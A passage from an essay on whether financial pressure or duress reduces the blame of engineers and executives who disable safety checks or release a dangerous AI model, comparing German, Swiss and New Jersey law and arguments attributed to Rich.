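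That engineer might even have a good excuse. Suppose she has a sick child whose treatment depends on the company's health insurance, and her manager tells her to switch off a safety check or leave. If the child would die without the treatment and she had no other way to get it, she would face the kind of danger that section 35 describes, but her excuse wouldn't cover the manager.

The directors can't plan to rely on an excuse either. If board minutes recorded that they expected a court to forgive them, the minutes would show that fear hadn't stopped them from thinking clearly. People who are still deciding what to do need to know whether the release would be right, and it could be excusable without being right.

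### Less blame instead of none

Pressure comes in degrees, so it should be able to reduce a person's blame without removing it entirely. Under New Jersey's statute, reproduced in Justia's *Section 2C:2-9* (2023), duress can reduce murder to manslaughter. Under section 35 of the German code, a court can often reduce a person's sentence even if it thinks they should have accepted the danger, for example because they caused it. A life sentence can then fall to as little as three years in prison, and the maximum for other prison terms falls by a quarter.

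These rules apply only to the threats that could have provided a full excuse, so they don't help someone who feared for a company. But German judges may also consider any offender's motives and financial circumstances when sentencing. The Swiss code goes further and requires courts to reduce the penalty if someone acted to save property that they could reasonably have been expected to give up. Under that wording, the example firm's chief executive would get a lighter sentence even for a release that was plainly wrong, if the court accepted that the danger to the firm was immediate.

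Rich would also leave such differences to sentencing. Rich argues that guilt has no degrees, so a company that committed only a tiny crime to save itself is still guilty, but a court can give it a lighter punishment. American courts already reduce fines for companies that can't pay them, though being unable to pay doesn't make a company less to blame.

Some reduction in blame seems fair, because an executive who endangers the public to save 5,000 colleagues' jobs is less selfish than one who does it for a bonus. But the motives are usually mixed, since the executive's own shares also become worthless if the firm fails. Rich describes a woman who is already almost certain to join a robbery when someone threatens to stab her if she refuses. She can't plead duress, because the threat isn't her main reason for taking part. Similarly, the pressure of insolvency would excuse very little if the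 executive had always wanted to release the model.

Even if financial pressure greatly reduced the chief executive's blame, a lot would remain. If it halved their responsibility for 1,000 expected deaths, the rest would be comparable to full responsibility for 500.
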